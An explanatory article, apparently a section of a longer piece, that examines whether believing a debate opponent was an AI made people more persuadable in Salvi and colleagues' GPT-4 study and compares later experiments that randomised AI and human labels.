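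## Did people change their minds more when they believed they faced an AI?

Participants who thought they had debated an AI ended up agreeing more with their opponent than those who thought they had debated a human. Salvi and colleagues estimate that the first group's odds of greater agreement were 37.4% higher (95% interval 3.03% to 83.3%, *P* = 0.03). If 40% of the people who answered "human" ended above some point on the agreement scale, about 48% of those who answered "AI" would end above it. The lower end of the interval is close to zero and the analysis was probably exploratory, so the association is suggestive at best.

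Salvi and colleagues also give the average opinion change for each combination of real and perceived opponent. The numbers of participants are approximate:

| Real opponent | Perceived opponent | Participants | Average opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 234 | −0.29 |
| Human | AI | 216 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 75 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 225 | +0.08 |

With both kinds of opponent, people who answered "AI" had a higher average opinion change toward their opponent's side, by 0.19 points when they faced a human and 0.08 when they faced GPT-4. People who faced a human moved away from their opponent's side on average whatever they believed, but those who suspected an AI moved away less. Both gaps are imprecise. Individual opinion changes in the preprint had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.04 to 0.42 for the first gap and −0.23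 to 0.39 for the second.

Part of the overall association reflects which opponent people actually had. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters, and people answered "AI" more often when they faced it, so "AI" answers would go together with more opinion change even if belief about the opponent had no effect. Across both kinds of opponent, the average change was about −0.01 for people who answered "AI" and −0.22 for people who answered "human", a gap of 0.21 points. Comparing only people who had the same kind of real opponent reduces the gap to about 0.15. Salvi and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the 37.4% figure includes such an adjustment.

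### Leniency or better arguments?

Salvi and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have been more lenient towards an opponent they took for a machine, because losing a debate is easier to accept when the opponent isn't human. Or they may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so well written.

If leniency is the explanation, suspecting an AI during the debate causes a participant to report more agreement afterwards than she would have conceded to a person. She may only find it less embarrassing to change her answer, without having changed her mind any further.

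If argument quality explains the link, believing they faced an AI did not itself change people's minds. Good arguments would have been both more persuasive and more likely to seem written by an AI. People may also have reasoned backwards from their own reaction. Someone who notices that a stranger's three-minute rebuttal has moved her may decide that no ordinary person could have written it.

All of these accounts predict the pattern in the table, and the data can't distinguish between them. Participants gave their final opinion and their guess about the opponent in the same exit survey, so there is no record of which they formed first. The researchers randomly assigned the opponent, but participants formed their own beliefs about it from the same texts that were meant to persuade them. Asking for the guess halfway through the debate would only partly solve this, since participants would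 already have read the opponent's opening.

The 216 people who mistook a human for an AI may have faced opponents who wrote unusually formal or well-informed arguments. If so, the 0.19-point gap between them and the 234 who answered "human" could be due entirely to the difference in arguments.

### Does belief explain GPT-4's advantage?

If people concede more easily to a machine, GPT-4 might have beaten the human debaters simply because more people recognised it as one. Salvi and colleagues checked this by controlling for the perceived opponent in their regression. The estimated effect of personalised GPT-4, compared with ordinary debates between humans, fell from +81.2% to +70.2% (95% interval 17.8% to 146.0%, *P* < 0.01). About nine tenths of the effect remained on the model's logarithmic scale.

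The table supports this. Opinion change averaged about 0.06 points with GPT-4 and −0.20 with humans, a difference of 0.26. The share of people who answered "AI" was 27 percentage points higher with GPT-4. Even if believing they faced an AI caused the whole 0.15-point gap between people who answered "AI" and people who answered "human" about the same kind of opponent, it would contribute only 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.04 points, or roughly 15% of GPT-4's advantage. Belief can explain little of the difference because almost half of the people who faced a human also thought they were facing an AI.

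The small fall from 81.2% to 70.2% also helps in judging whether the 37.4% figure is adjusted for the real opponent. Controlling for the belief that the opponent was an AI reduces GPT-4's estimated effect by roughly the belief's own association multiplied by the difference between conditions in how often people held it. The reduction was 0.063 on the logarithmic scale, and dividing that by 0.27 gives 0.23, or an association of about +26% with the real opponent held constant. That is lower than 37.4%, so the published figure may well be unadjusted. But if the two conditions differed by 20 percentage points in "AI" answers instead of 27, the same calculation would give about 37%. Refitting the model to the released debates would show whether the figure is adjusted.

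The +70.2% estimate needs more caution than the +81.2% estimate, which compares randomly assigned groups. The +70.2% estimate controls for perceived opponent, so it compares people who gave the same answer about whether they had faced a human or an AI. That answer depended partly on their actual opponent, so controlling for it can bias the estimate in either direction.

Suppose, for example, that belief has no effect on opinion, that polished arguments move people 0.4 points more than plain ones, and that people answer "AI" if an argument is polished and "human" if it is plain. If 75% of GPT-4's arguments and 48% of the humans' are polished, GPT-4 has a real advantage of 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.11 points. But people who gave the same answer all read the same kind of argument, so GPT-4 has no advantage within either group. Comparing people within these groups would therefore make belief seem to explain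 GPT-4's whole advantage, even though it had no effect.

Suppose instead that 48% of participants are suspicious people who answer "AI" whoever they face and are harder to persuade. The others always recognise a human and recognise GPT-4 about half the time. Everyone who answers "AI" after facing a human is then suspicious, compared with about two thirds of those who answer "AI" after facing GPT-4. Among people who answer "AI", GPT-4 would therefore look more persuasive even if it had no advantage.

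Salvi and colleagues conclude that the treatment effects seem tied to "the intrinsic capabilities of AI to generate better arguments". Their check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 persuaded people mainly because they recognised it as an AI. But it doesn't test the quality of the arguments or rule out other explanations for the humans' weaker results, such as time pressure.

### Experiments that randomised the label

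To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have to change what people think about the source while keeping the arguments the same. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told some participants that the author was an expert AI model and others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

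The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more, *P* = 0.27). Messages with the AI label and messages with no label raised support by almost the same amount. Disbelief in the labels can't easily explain these results, since 94.6% of people who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed it.

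These results suggest that an AI label makes a message little, if at all, more persuasive. But they are a weak test of whether people are more lenient toward an AI opponent, because someone who reads a single message isn't in a debate they could lose.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, which the researchers took from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments because persuasion had worked relatively well on them. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the disclosure varied:

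| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The identity label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Adding the aim and instructions reduced persuasion by about half compared with the label alone, a drop of 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

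The label could hardly have changed what participants believed about whether they were talking to an AI, because 98% to 99% of them in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been. The experiment therefore shows that a label adds little when people already know what they are talking to, but not what would have happened if some of them had believed they were talking to a person.

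Disclosing intent doesn't explain the association in Salvi and colleagues' debates either, since everyone knew that their opponent was arguing for the other side. It also isn't clear that knowing about the intent is enough to weaken persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them reduced its effect by only 1.8 points, with an interval that includes zero (from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 stronger). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed more than intent, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, and their design can't separate the effects of each part of the disclosure.

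### Closer to a debate

Two other experiments did vary whether people thought they were arguing with a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each talked with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers described GPT-4o to participants as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts under both descriptions.

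The word "expert" only implied a human. In their comments, 45% of the people who saw it clearly took the expert for a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues also compared people by whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI, much as Salvi and colleagues did, and found no significant difference in belief change. They warn that this comparison has the same weakness, because the conversation may have influenced who people thought they were talking to.

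In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tested an idea very close to leniency. They expected people to give way more readily to an AI, partly because disagreeing with a machine should threaten their self-image less. Their participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Some debated their belief for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers presented either as an AI or as a person, such as a communication student.

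People changed their minds less when they believed they faced an AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). People also found the supposed AI slightly more threatening to their self-image, and less neutral.

This is evidence against leniency, but the comparison is flawed because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. They made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group, so the human-label group may have included more credulous people, who might also be easier to persuade.

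None of these experiments recreates the conditions of Salvi and colleagues' debates. Gallegos and colleagues' participants had no live opponent, and nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's knew they were talking to an AI. Boissin's and Ballot's participants discussed their own beliefs, whereas the debaters had to defend a randomly assigned side against an opponent defending the other side. People may mind conceding less when they didn't choose their position, and facing a human may matter more in a contest than in a conversation.

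A direct test would keep the debate format and randomly tell participants, before the opening, that their opponent is a human or an AI, regardless of which they actually face. Salvi and colleagues propose a simpler design that tells participants at the start who their opponent really is. Truthful labels alone would not separate the effect of belief from the effect of the arguments, because everyone who believed they faced an AI would be reading GPT-4's arguments.
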